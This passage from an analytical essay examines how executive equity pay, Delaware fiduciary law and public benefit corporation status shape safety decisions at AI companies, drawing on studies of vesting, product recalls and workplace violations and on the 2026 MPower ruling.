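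Rose and Wolfram (2002), in *Regulating Executive Pay*, reached a similar conclusion from data on nearly 1,400 companies. Salaries clustered around $1 million, as the theory of an official benchmark predicts. Yet the companies most exposed to the rule did not noticeably change their total pay or tie it more closely to performance. Three-quarters of the companies qualified at least one form of pay for the exemption, according to *Does the Tax Code Influence CEO Compensation?*, an NBER summary of the same research.

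The timing also counts against the rule as the main cause. The share of chief executives receiving options in a given year rose from 30 percent in 1980 to nearly 70 percent in 1994, when the rule had only just taken effect. After Congress abolished the exemption for performance pay in 2017, large companies continued to pay their executives mostly in equity.

Accounting may have mattered more than tax. Companies did not have to record an expense when they granted ordinary options, so their profits looked higher than if they had paid the same amount in cash. Murphy came to believe that directors saw options as nearly free and so granted too many to too many people. This explanation is compatible with pressure from investors, since options gave boards an apparently cheap way to please shareholders.

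### The same duties, different aims

Rock argues that these changes solved the problem Berle and Means had described, with little help from corporate law and without judges giving directors a stricter duty to shareholders. Equity pay aligned managers' financial interests with shareholders', and concentrated investors and more independent boards also pushed managers to serve shareholders. By about 2010, he writes, managers and directors largely thought like shareholders about the most important decisions.

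Rock's main example is the sale of a company. Delaware's courts had let boards use strong defences against hostile bids, so a chief executive who wanted to keep the job could often block a buyer. Rock asks whether a chief executive would still want to. A typical chief executive of a large company earned about $5 million a year in salary and bonus, held about $40 million in shares or their equivalent, and stayed about six years. Suppose one in the fourth year receives an offer 20 percent above the market price. The holdings gain $8 million, and a standard severance agreement pays nearly three years' salary and bonus, or about $15 million. Accepting the offer therefore brings $23 million, compared with $10 million for working two more years.

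The comparison is rough, because an executive who refuses keeps the shares, which might rise further, and one who accepts may find another well-paid job. Rock also cites about 3,000 acquisitions and only 92 hostile bids from 1996 to 2000. He estimates that staggered boards combined with other defences kept at most eleven companies independent. These figures leave out buyers who never made an offer because they expected to lose, but they fit his claim that managers had stopped using much of the protection the law gave them.

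Rock has some reservations about the result. A chief executive might sell when shareholders would do better to wait, and executives who think like shareholders may take risks at lenders' expense. He reminds directors that the aim is to build valuable companies, and that a higher share price is not an end in itself.

The effect of pay is hard to separate from that of the other changes because they happened together. Still, if Rock is right that pay can redirect managers even when their duties stay the same, the new duties at OpenAI and Anthropic may do little to offset equity pay. The parallel is weaker for investors, who have far less power over Anthropic's board than the funds of the 1990s had over the companies they owned.

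### What the courts require

People who believe the law requires companies to maximize profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 dividend case, first. The court stated that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. But Henry Ford owned 58 percent of the company, and the Dodge brothers, who sued, owned 10 percent and had started a rival carmaker. The case can therefore also be read as protecting minority shareholders from a controlling owner.

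In *Revlon* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that once the sale of a company had become inevitable, the directors' job was to get shareholders the best price. Before that point, they could consider other groups if shareholders stood to benefit in some way. The directors of Revlon, a cosmetics company, had resisted a bid from Ronald Perelman and favoured another buyer, partly because its offer protected holders of the company's debt.

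In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware judge William Chandler applied similar reasoning to a company that was not for sale. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist, ran it largely as a community service and charged for very few advertisements. eBay owned 28 percent. The two men adopted a defence that would have diluted eBay's stake if eBay bought more shares, which they said would protect the site's culture. Chandler struck the defence down but did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements. He held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy that openly sought not to maximize its economic value for stockholders.

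Outside such cases, directors keep their usual wide latitude under the business judgment rule. In 1989 Time's directors rejected Paramount's offer of $200 a share, far above the market price, because they preferred their own plan to buy Warner, and the Delaware courts allowed it.

Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, drew on this latitude in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) to argue that American law had never required directors of an ordinary public company to maximize profit. She reasoned that the remarks in *Dodge* were not needed to decide the case, *Revlon* applies only to certain sales, and the business judgment rule protects nearly all other board decisions. She also rejected Friedman's premise that shareholders own the company, saying that they own shares, which carry limited rights, and that the company owns its assets.

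Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, replied that Stout had confused what courts enforce with what the law requires. Courts defer to directors because judges are poor at running businesses, and directors can easily describe a generous decision as good for shareholders in the long run. Directors who admit to putting someone other than shareholders first lose that protection, as Newmark and Buckmaster did. Strine did not much like this rule, and *Restoration* (Strine 2020), a reply to Rock, argues for giving stakeholders a larger role.

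Stout describes practice better, since directors who cite long-run value rarely lose in court. Strine's point matters more to a company that wants to say openly that its mission may cost shareholders money. Directors' beliefs about the law may have had more influence than the law itself. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, cites the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the view that boards pursue profit partly because they think they are legally required to maximize shareholder value.

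### The Business Roundtable's 2019 statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable replaced its 1997 position. In the new statement, 181 chief executives declared a "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders" and promised to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. They did not say what a company should do when those groups' interests conflict.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, of Harvard Law School, asked the companies that signed who had approved the decision. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said their board had not. Chief executives rarely change major policies without their directors' approval, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that most signatories did not expect to change much. A kinder explanation is that the chief executives thought they already treated stakeholders well. Several companies said this when shareholders later asked how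 they would carry out the statement.

Accounting professors Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal found that signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often than other companies in the same industries. Much of that record predates the statement, so it casts more doubt on the claim that these companies were already treating stakeholders well than on what they did afterwards.

Bebchuk and Tallarita then examined the corporate documents of more than a hundred signatories. Many companies had revised their governance guidelines since signing, but they had generally added nothing that improved the position of stakeholders, and most guidelines still put shareholders first. The companies also kept paying directors in ways that tied their wealth closely to the share price. Bebchuk has long argued for stronger shareholder rights and was sceptical of the statement from the start, but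 anyone can check the documents.

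## Does equity pay change what executives do?

Researchers have found that equity pay does seem to change executives' decisions, usually by modest amounts. The direction depends a good deal on whether executives hold shares or options, and on how soon they can sell. American companies changed in so many ways after 1980 that researchers can't tell from history alone how much of the change equity pay caused. They have since looked for narrower evidence, ideally cases in which some executives stood to gain or lose more from the share price than others for reasons unrelated to the business.

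### Gains from value and gains from risk

Equity gives executives a reason to raise the company's value. Options add a reason to take risks. Economists call the first incentive delta and the second vega, and delta follows from a simple formula:

Change in personal wealth = fraction of the company owned × change in the company's value

Suppose an executive with an annual salary of $1 million owns 1 percent of a company worth $100 billion. She is deciding whether to postpone a new model for three months of safety tests, which would lower the company's value by 2 percent. The delay would cut the value of her $1 billion stake by $20 million, which is twenty times her annual salary. A colleague with the same salary but no shares would lose nothing, as long as he kept his job.

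This assumes that the tests bring the company no benefit. Suppose instead that releasing the model untested carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cut the company's value by 40 percent, and that the tests would prevent it. The expected cost of releasing now is then 4 percent of the company's value, or $40 million for her, so the delay leaves her $20 million better off on average. She would favour waiting if she thought the chance of an accident was above 5 percent. In this case, her shares give her a reason to be careful that her salaried colleague lacks.

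The answer changes again if she can sell three-quarters of her shares after the release but before anyone outside the company learns of the danger. Skipping the delay still saves her $20 million, but her expected loss from an accident is only $10 million because she still holds just a quarter of her shares. She gains by releasing now, although the company's shareholders as a group would do better to wait. This depends on buyers not knowing about the danger, since they would otherwise pay less for her shares.

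Options can make a bad gamble attractive even to someone who can't sell early. Suppose a company's shares trade at $80 and an executive holds options with an exercise price of $80. A cautious plan would keep the price at $80, and a risky one has an even chance of moving it to $100 or $50. The risky plan costs shareholders $5 a share on average. The option holder makes $20 a share if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average gain of $10. That gain would be the same if the price fell to $5 instead of $50.

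The effect fades once the share price is far above the exercise price. An option to buy at $3 would pay $97 or $47 under the risky plan and $77 under the cautious one, so its holder would lose $5 on average by choosing the risky plan, the same as a shareholder. In a company that has grown quickly, recent recruits may therefore have more to gain from volatility than the people who joined first.

### Vesting and investment

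It is hard to tell whether equity pay changes what executives do by comparing companies that pay a lot in equity with companies that don't, because boards choose pay to suit the business. A young, fast-growing company may grant many options and take many risks without the options causing the risk-taking.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, got around much of this problem by studying when equity vests. They reasoned that an executive who plans to hold her shares for ten years has little reason to care about next month's price. The short-term incentive depends on what she is about to sell:

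Short-term incentive = shares owned × fraction about to be sold × share price

An executive with a million shares at $50 owns $50 million of equity, but if she plans to sell a tenth of it this quarter, only $5 million depends on the current price. Researchers can't observe her plans, and her actual sales could mislead them, because bad news might lead her both to sell and to cut investment. Vesting dates are more useful because boards usually fix them several years ahead, and executives tend to sell some shares when they vest, partly to spread risk and partly to pay tax.

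Edmans and colleagues studied chief executives at American listed companies, mostly from 2006 to 2010, and compared each company with itself across quarters, using 26,724 quarterly observations. When the amount of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares, and growth in spending on research, buildings and equipment fell by an annualized 0.2 percent of the company's assets. This reduction equalled 11 percent of the average investment rate and was about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters, and chief executives' share sales were concentrated just after the guidance.

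The cuts were small, possibly because the executives had much more equity still to vest. On average, they had $785,000 vesting in a quarter and another $5.7 million unvested, so anything that badly damaged the company would have cost them more than they gained.

Edmans and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first was that boards had scheduled vesting for periods when they expected few good projects. But the pattern survived when the researchers counted only grants at least two years old, and few boards can forecast a particular quarter that far ahead. The second was that executives were cutting waste. A general drive for efficiency should have improved the companies' costs and sales growth, and it did not, but this evidence is indirect because no one could observe whether the abandoned projects were good. Edmans (2019) treats this as a separate problem in *The long term consequences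 of short term incentives*, because showing that pay causes a cut does not show that the cut reduces long-term value.

The link between vesting and investment is fairly secure. Edmans and colleagues cite a study by Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner that used a different method and reached a consistent result. Investment fell at companies that had brought vesting forward because of a change in accounting rules. Neither study measured safety research, but like the spending they did measure, it costs money now and pays off later, if at all.

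### What happens when executives have to wait?

If equity that vests soon encourages short-term decisions, equity that executives must hold for longer should encourage long-term ones. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, Flammer and Bansal (2017) found this effect, as well as benefits for some stakeholders.

One study covers 808 proposals, voted on by shareholders of large American companies between 1997 and 2012, to pay executives more in long-term forms. These included shares or options they could not cash in quickly, and plans that paid out only if they met goals several years away. Most proposals failed by wide margins, and the companies where they passed differed from the rest. But a company where 50.1 percent of votes favour a proposal should be much like one where 49.9 percent do. A 2005 proposal at Lucent, a telecommunications equipment maker, passed with 50.1 percent.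 Comparing companies just above and just below the threshold, a method economists call regression discontinuity, comes close to assigning long-term pay by lottery.

On the day of the vote, shares in companies where a proposal narrowly passed did 1.14 percent better than shares in companies where one narrowly failed. Profitability dipped slightly at first, by too little to distinguish from chance. Two to four years later, annual operating profit had risen by 0.9 percentage points as a share of assets. Research spending, measured the same way, rose by about 0.4 points from an average of 3.9 percent. The companies also produced more patents, with a larger share of both great successes and complete failures.

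Flammer and Bansal measured the treatment of stakeholders using ratings from KLD, an investment advisory firm that counted companies' good practices. The average company had about 4.5. Passing a proposal added 0.6 over the following years, mostly in the treatment of employees, with some in environmental practice. The estimated gains for customers and society were close to zero and not statistically significant. The researchers had partly expected this, because training and good working conditions repay a company over time, while charity and free products for poor customers may not.

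Long-term equity seems to have helped the groups whose good treatment eventually raises profits, which matters for a company whose promise is to humanity. The ratings also counted only strengths, so a company could have improved its score while doing as much harm as before.

The comparison is convincing for companies near the threshold, but only 65 votes fell within five percentage points of it and 152 within ten. The votes were not binding, although long-term pay did rise afterwards. The results may not apply to companies without activist shareholders, which makes them harder to use for AI companies whose investors have little say.

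Flammer and Bansal's findings are compatible with those of Edmans and colleagues. Both suggest that executives respond to when they can cash out their equity, and both are consistent with equity pay doing less damage when that date is distant. Research on directly rewarding social goals is more mixed. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that companies that added social criteria to executives' pay became more valuable and more focused on the long term. But Loaiza and Probst (2026), in *Rewarding Green Goals*, found that environmental bonuses had small and statistically insignificant effects on emissions.

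### Options, recalls and workplace violations

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame studied product recalls, which, unlike the evidence above, concern people getting hurt. According to Gilroy's *Throwing caution to the wind* (2015), their 2004 to 2011 sample covered 386 chief executives of public companies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, which made food, personal care products, medicines and medical devices. The researchers measured how much of each chief executive's pay came from options over two years and then counted serious recalls in the next. Moving from 25 percent options to 75 percent raised the probability of a recall by 35 percent, according to a summary quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016).

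Because pay was measured first, it is unlikely that recalls were changing the pay. But an ambitious board might both grant many options and rush products to market, and Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, rightly calls the result a correlation. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of safety. American device makers usually decide for themselves whether to recall a product, so a recall shows both that the product was dangerous and that the company was willing to admit it. A company that hid its defects would look safe in these figures.

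In *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee of the University of Illinois and three colleagues examined 2,144 recalls by 50 medical device companies between 2002 and 2015, measuring how long each company waited to act after learning of a defect. Companies whose chief executives owned more of the shares waited longer, particularly when the defect was severe. In the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Paper: CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing*, Mukherjee puts the difference at 26 days for a 2 percent increase in the proportion of the company the chief executive owned.

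This study comes closest to the decision whether to hold back an AI model, because in both cases executives have worrying information that outsiders lack, and acting on it will reduce the company's sales. On average, the share price fell nearly twice as far after a recall when the company waited an extra three weeks, so an executive protecting the value of her own shares should have acted sooner. Perhaps executives with a lot to lose hoped the problem would turn out to be minor. Mukherjee leaves open whether they delayed on purpose. The slowest recalls may also have involved the most complicated defects, which would have hurt the share price anyway, and the researchers could not assign share ownership at random.

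*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* offers better evidence of causation. It covers 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018 and uses penalties that federal agencies imposed for breaches of safety and labour law. When a chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher, the company had 6.7 percent more violations and paid 5.5 percent more in penalties. The average company had only 0.4 violations a year, so the increase amounts to roughly 27 extra violations a year across a thousand companies.

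To test whether options were responsible, the researchers used an accounting change. From 2005 companies had to record the cost of options as an expense, which made options less appealing to boards, and many companies granted fewer. The number and severity of violations then fell. The rule has no obvious connection with factory safety, so the drop is hard to explain unless options played a part. But the rule took effect for listed companies at about the same time, so other changes in that period could also have contributed. Other researchers who used the rule to study investment and borrowing reached mixed results, and one group found little sign that companies took fewer risks in those areas after cutting back on options.

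The extra violations seem to have come from lower spending on things such as safety and from heavier workloads. Monika Tarsalewska gives a similar explanation in HR Grapevine (2025), saying that managers under pressure to perform often adopt practices that raise profits at the expense of workers' safety. The companies with more violations were more profitable, and the average company in the whole sample paid only $148,000 a year in penalties. Shareholders who wanted the highest return would have had little reason to object. Making executives hold their shares longer might not help if the savings last and the fines stay small.

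### Permission to protect stakeholders

The research discussed so far covers cases where pay changes but directors' legal duties do not. By contrast, Bebchuk and Tallarita, with Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University, studied companies where the law had given directors more freedom to protect stakeholders, but directors still profited personally from selling the company at a high price.

More than thirty American states eventually passed constituency statutes, many of them during the takeover battles of the 1980s. These laws let directors consider employees, suppliers, local communities and others when deciding whether to sell the company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021) read the documents for 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, under the statutes of 17 states. Private equity buyers borrow heavily and often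 cut jobs, so directors who cared about staff had good reason to ask for protection for them in these sales.

The directors negotiated for a median of almost six months and got better terms in 78 percent of the sales. The table shows who gained and how much, in 2020 dollars.

| Group | What the sale brought them |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | Median price 25% above the market price |
| Top executives, as a team | Median $13.1 million for their shares and vested options, plus $8.1 million in other payments |
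| Outside directors, as a team | Median $8.1 million for their shares and vested options, plus $1.0 million in other payments |
| Employees | Limits on dismissals in 3% of sales; pay and benefits maintained for a time, usually about a year, in 68% |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of sales |
| Customers | One promise, about privacy |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |

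Even these protections were mostly symbolic, because nearly all the agreements barred employees and other third parties from enforcing them. When the food company Heinz was sold in 2013, its executives received about $394 million in total. The agreement included a pledge to keep the headquarters in Pittsburgh. Two months after the sale closed, the new owners announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in that city.

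Bebchuk and colleagues did not compare these sales with sales in states without a statute. They argue that no comparison was needed, because a law cannot have produced benefits that are absent. That argument is sound, but the reason for the failure is less certain, because they identify executives' and directors' incentives mainly by eliminating other explanations. For example, directors might have feared that shareholders would vote down a lower price. But even in 30 sales where the price was more than 25 percent above the market and holders of more than 70 percent of the shares approved, Bebchuk and colleagues found only two protections of any kind: a one-year pledge about a headquarters and a promise to keep 25 named employees.

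Directors who cared most about their staff might also have refused to sell, which would keep them out of the sample. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that such directors would more often have sold with protections for staff, since a good price leaves money to pay for them.

Nearly everyone selling these companies owned shares, so the study can't show whether directors without equity would have done better. Many of the sellers were also about to leave, and buyers had firmly committed to keeping the chief executive in only 27 percent of cases. By contrast, the managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's research, who paid higher wages once takeovers became harder, had to keep working with the people they paid. Part of the apparent influence of equity in these sales may instead be sellers' indifference to what happened after they left.

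### Founders who are already rich

Most of the executives in these studies were well paid but not billionaires. The chief executives that Edmans and colleagues studied had a few million dollars of equity still to vest, enough to change how they lived. A founder with $10 billion who loses $200 million can still buy anything she could before. The formula measures the size of her loss but not how much she minds it. She may care more about her reputation, beating a rival or keeping control of the company.

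The Notre Dame researchers found that options had little or no effect on recalls at companies still run by their founders. Adam Wowak and his colleagues suggest that founders may care more about protecting their companies than about making a fortune. Morgenson adds that founders usually own a lot of shares already, which exposes them to losses as well as gains.

Mukherjee's findings make this less reassuring. Founders tend to be large owners, and in his data the companies with large owners were the ones slow to recall products. Fewer recalls under founders could mean safer products or more reluctance to admit defects, and the two studies don't show which. Even if money has stopped mattering to a founder, it probably still matters to the executives and engineers who tell her whether a product is safe.

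### Risks too rare to count

Researchers could study recalls and workplace violations because there were thousands of them. Investors and boards can learn from them too, and a chief executive who cuts corners may see the results while she still owns shares. AI catastrophes have no comparable record, so researchers cannot estimate in the same way how equity pay affects their likelihood.

The formula also suggests that equity would be a poor guide in such a case. Suppose the executive with the $1 billion stake believes that releasing the model untested carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy her $100 billion company. Her expected loss from releasing is $10 million, while the delay would still cost her $20 million. Shareholders as a whole would lose an expected $1 billion by releasing and a certain $2 billion by waiting. Requiring her to hold every share for thirty years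 would not change the comparison.

If the same disaster would also do $1 trillion of damage to other people, their expected loss is $10 billion, five times the cost of the delay. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so her pay reflects hardly any of that harm. She might well refuse to release the model anyway, out of conscience or because she and her family would be among the victims, but that would be against her financial interest.

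## What must directors of a public benefit corporation do, and who can make them?

Directors of an ordinary company could leave most of that $10 billion out of their decision, because they have to consider harm to other people only to the extent that it also hurts shareholders. Directors of a PBC would have to take the victims into account, but the victims could not sue if the directors ignored them, and shareholders can vote to end the duty.

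### The duty to balance

Delaware created the PBC in 2013. The rules are in eight short sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Section 362 requires a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. The benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The listed examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects, so a company can choose almost any goal.

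Sections 362 and 365 require directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the named public benefit, but neither ranks or weights them.

In the example of the untested model, releasing it at once left shareholders an expected $1 billion better off, after allowing for the risk to the company, and cost everyone else an expected $10 billion. Directors would therefore delay the release if they gave a dollar of loss to outsiders more than a tenth of the weight they gave a dollar of loss to shareholders. If they gave it only a twentieth, they would release the model, and the statute does not forbid so low a weight.

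Under Section 365(b), directors meet their duties in such decisions if they are informed and disinterested, and if the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, call this a statutory business judgment rule, because it protects PBC directors much as courts already protect directors of ordinary corporations. Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to people on account of their interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Directors must weigh the public's interests, but they owe that duty to the company and its shareholders.

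### Directors who own shares

Under section 365(c), directors who hold equity can still count as "disinterested". Owning shares creates a conflict of interest in a balancing decision only if it would also do so in an ordinary company. For example, a director who also owned part of a company bidding for the PBC would have a conflict, because she would gain something that other shareholders wouldn't.

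This rule makes sense in an ordinary company, whose directors are supposed to serve shareholders. In a PBC, directors must weigh shareholders' interests against other people's, and their own shares give them a personal stake in the shareholders' side. If the executive with the $1 billion holding sits on the board and votes against the delay, she protects $20 million of her own money, but Delaware law still treats her as disinterested. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites Bebchuk and Tallarita for the view that directors whom investors appoint and pay in line with the share price will put shareholder value first.

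Founders and investors fill many start-up boards, and nearly all of them own shares. If a stricter rule treated share ownership as a conflict, they would lose the statute's protection even when they favoured the public, and fewer of them would probably choose PBC status.

Section 365(c) also limits directors' personal liability. If directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance competing interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a charter excuse them from paying damages and let the company cover their legal costs. A company can set a stricter standard in its charter.

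### Reports and lawsuits

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

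An AI company could therefore choose to report a rising number of safety tests without disclosing whether any result had ever delayed a product. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press story on Boston 25 News similarly said that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, expects a listed company to disclose much more in response to investors' questions.

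Section 367 limits who can sue over a failure to balance. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need a stake of $2 billion. At Anthropic, they would have needed about 24,000 shares at November's offering price, and the average employee holds more than twenty times that. The IPO therefore made such a suit far easier to bring, although Anthropic's trust probably could not bring one, because its single special share has no economic value.

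A charity or a worried engineer could in theory use this right to defend the mission. The suit would be expensive, and winning might lower the value of the plaintiff's shares. Weiss reports no known case of this kind in Delaware.

People who own no shares cannot sue under these provisions. They may have other claims, such as for damages after an accident, but those don't depend on PBC status. State attorneys general supervise charities but generally not PBCs. They could review OpenAI's restructuring because it began as a charity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), they prompted OpenAI to drop a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight.

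### The same delay at an ordinary company

Weiss doubts that PBC status gives the directors of an AI start-up much that they don't already have. An ordinary board can defend three more months of testing as good for shareholders in the long run, and a shareholder who challenged the decision would have to show that the directors acted in bad faith or that the decision was so irrational that it wasted the company's assets. Investors can also promise in advance not to sue over certain decisions, and Delaware courts have upheld narrow promises of this kind.

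Most start-up investors would not want to sue anyway. Venture capital firms depend on founders' goodwill to get into future deals, and a reputation for suing founders would hurt their chances.

Weiss is just as sceptical that PBC status restrains directors who care too little about safety. He cites *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, which called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice". He largely agrees, but he thinks investors and founders could write stronger controls, such as a veto over risky releases, into the charter of an ordinary company.

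Weiss's argument works best for a modest delay at a private company. The protections he describes all have limits that matter for a larger sacrifice. He acknowledges that a promise not to sue does not cover directors who deliberately give up shareholders' money for safety. A decision never to sell a profitable product is also much harder to defend as good for shareholders than a short delay, particularly if the directors are as open about their aims as craigslist's controllers were. Venture capitalists' restraint also protects directors less once a company is listed, since its new shareholders may be strangers with no future deals to protect.

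The table compares how Delaware law treats the two kinds of company, assuming that the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest.

| Board's decision | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the model because safety will pay off for shareholders | Courts defer | Courts defer |
| Delay it while admitting that shareholders will lose overall | Open to challenge | Courts defer unless no sensible person would approve |
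| Release it without further tests | Courts defer | Courts defer on the same terms |
| Sell the company for less than the best price, to protect the mission | Breach of duty | Allowed, though a court might still ask whether the balance was reasonable |

### The first ruling

No Delaware court had ruled in writing on the duties of PBC directors in the thirteen years before *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, decided on 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) gives the facts. MPower was running out of cash and had promised its lenders to keep at least $17 million on hand. Two of those lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its shares, offered new money on harsh terms. They could convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50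 in the company's 2021 funding round, and their stake could rise to about 85 percent.

A committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for a better offer and accepted the deal. Other shareholders sued, mainly arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough. Both sides agreed that the deal was a sale of control, so in an ordinary company the *Revlon* rule would have required the directors to seek the best price.

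Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a PBC have no duty to pursue only the best price, because they must balance three sets of interests. He dismissed the case under section 365(b). The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had challenged only how it sought better financial terms. They had not alleged that it failed to inform itself about the students or anyone else the deal affected.

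The ruling strengthens the case that PBC status gives directors more freedom in choosing a buyer. Suppose one buyer bids $110 billion for an AI company and plans to disband its safety team, while another bids $100 billion and will keep the team. Once a sale was certain, directors of an ordinary company would have to take the higher bid, but PBC directors could take the lower one. However, a director with 1 percent of the shares would give up $100 million by taking the lower bid, and directors seldom used the similar freedom that constituency statutes gave them.

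Cook left open whether a court should review the sale of a PBC more strictly than an everyday decision and ask whether the directors struck a reasonable balance. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, note that he thought the MPower committee would probably have passed that test too. He also did not need to consider how much a director's shareholding might matter, because nobody had questioned the committee's independence.

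No student took part in the case, and the court did not decide whether the deal was good for students. Cooley stresses that MPower won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance, so the company did not have to prove that its directors had balanced the interests. The ruling may make it harder to sue on behalf of the mission. On Cooley's reading, plaintiffs must allege that the board failed to inform itself about all three interests. A shareholder who complained only about safety might therefore lose for the same reason as those who complained only about the price.

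Boards still have a reason to take the duty seriously. Cook twice pointed out that the plaintiffs could have asked for the company's records before suing, and Cooley expects future shareholders to do so. Directors who know that a court may read their minutes will at least want to discuss the public benefit and write down what they decided. If an AI company's board minutes showed that the directors had never asked about a known danger, they would find it harder to claim that their decision was informed.

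### How a company drops the status

Giving up PBC status is now easier. In 2013 a Delaware company needed the holders of 90 percent of its voting power to agree before it could become a PBC, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Lawmakers lowered this to two-thirds in 2015. In 2020 they removed the special voting requirement for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one, so a simple majority is enough for either unless the company's own documents require more.

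The board has to propose ending the public-benefit commitment before shareholders can vote on it, and the intended beneficiaries have no vote. A guardian that chooses most of the directors, such as Anthropic's trust, could therefore stop the proposal before it reaches shareholders. In a company without a guardian, the directors and shareholders who would profit from ending the commitment can end it together.

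xAI kept its status for about a year. Musk set the company up in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, which adds that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report. Those requirements are stricter than Delaware's, but they lapse when a company gives up the status. xAI did this in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* bases the date on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, which CNBC reported on in 2025. Customers and the public could have found the change in the state's records, but xAI didn't need their consent.

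Allbirds, a listed shoe company, publicly gave up its status as a public benefit corporation. In April 2026, after agreeing to sell its business for $39 million, about 1 percent of its peak market value, it announced that it would rent out computing power for AI instead. The company asked shareholders to remove references to its environmental public benefit from its charter, Fortune (2026) reports. The board unanimously backed the whole plan, citing losses in footwear and the chance to maximize shareholder value, according to Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary*.

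Shareholders voted on the charter amendment on 3 June. Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 26,898,660 votes for and 28,038 against, so about one vote in a thousand opposed it. The company then took the name Smartbird, and Stocktwits' *BIRD Stock To Finally Take Flight* reports that its shares rose to a one-month high. Allbirds was close to failure, so its shareholders had little to lose by starting again, and investors in a thriving PBC might not vote the same way. But the case does show that shareholders who invested in a company with an environmental mission may feel no attachment to that mission once the business stops making money.

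### Other listed companies

Few listed companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder Proposals Requesting Conversion to Public Benefit Corporations* counted ten in 2021, including the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, is also a listed PBC. Interest seemed to be growing, as investors at fifteen public companies voted in 2021 on shareholder proposals to convert, up from none in 2020. Veeva went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and converted in 2021, so a company can take on the duty after investors have bought its shares.

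In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) found only nineteen PBCs that were or had been listed by early 2024, excluding shell companies that raise money to buy another business. He read 359 charters, comparing those of the PBCs with those of ordinary companies of similar size and age incorporated in the same states, to see whether PBCs had made up for the weakness of the statute with stronger terms of their own. Such terms might make the charter harder to amend or protect the board from shareholder pressure.

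Some charters contained several such terms, some contained none, and most fell in between. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to include these terms. Dammann suggests that many weak charters reflect lawyers' inexperience with a new form, and he advises regulators not to tighten the rules yet. The same pattern could also arise if companies that wanted a firm commitment chose lawyers who knew how to write one, while companies with weak charters did not want one.

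His charter comparison can't show whether PBCs make different decisions from other companies. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. A company that sells glasses or insurance may never face a choice as expensive as holding back a leading AI model.

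## What does a profit cap change?

A profit cap can change what a company's shares pay their owners, while becoming a public benefit corporation does not. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has publicly tried a cap, from 2019 to 2025. Its best-known cap was so high that it probably changed few decisions for years. Even so, investors reportedly made removing it a condition of further funding.

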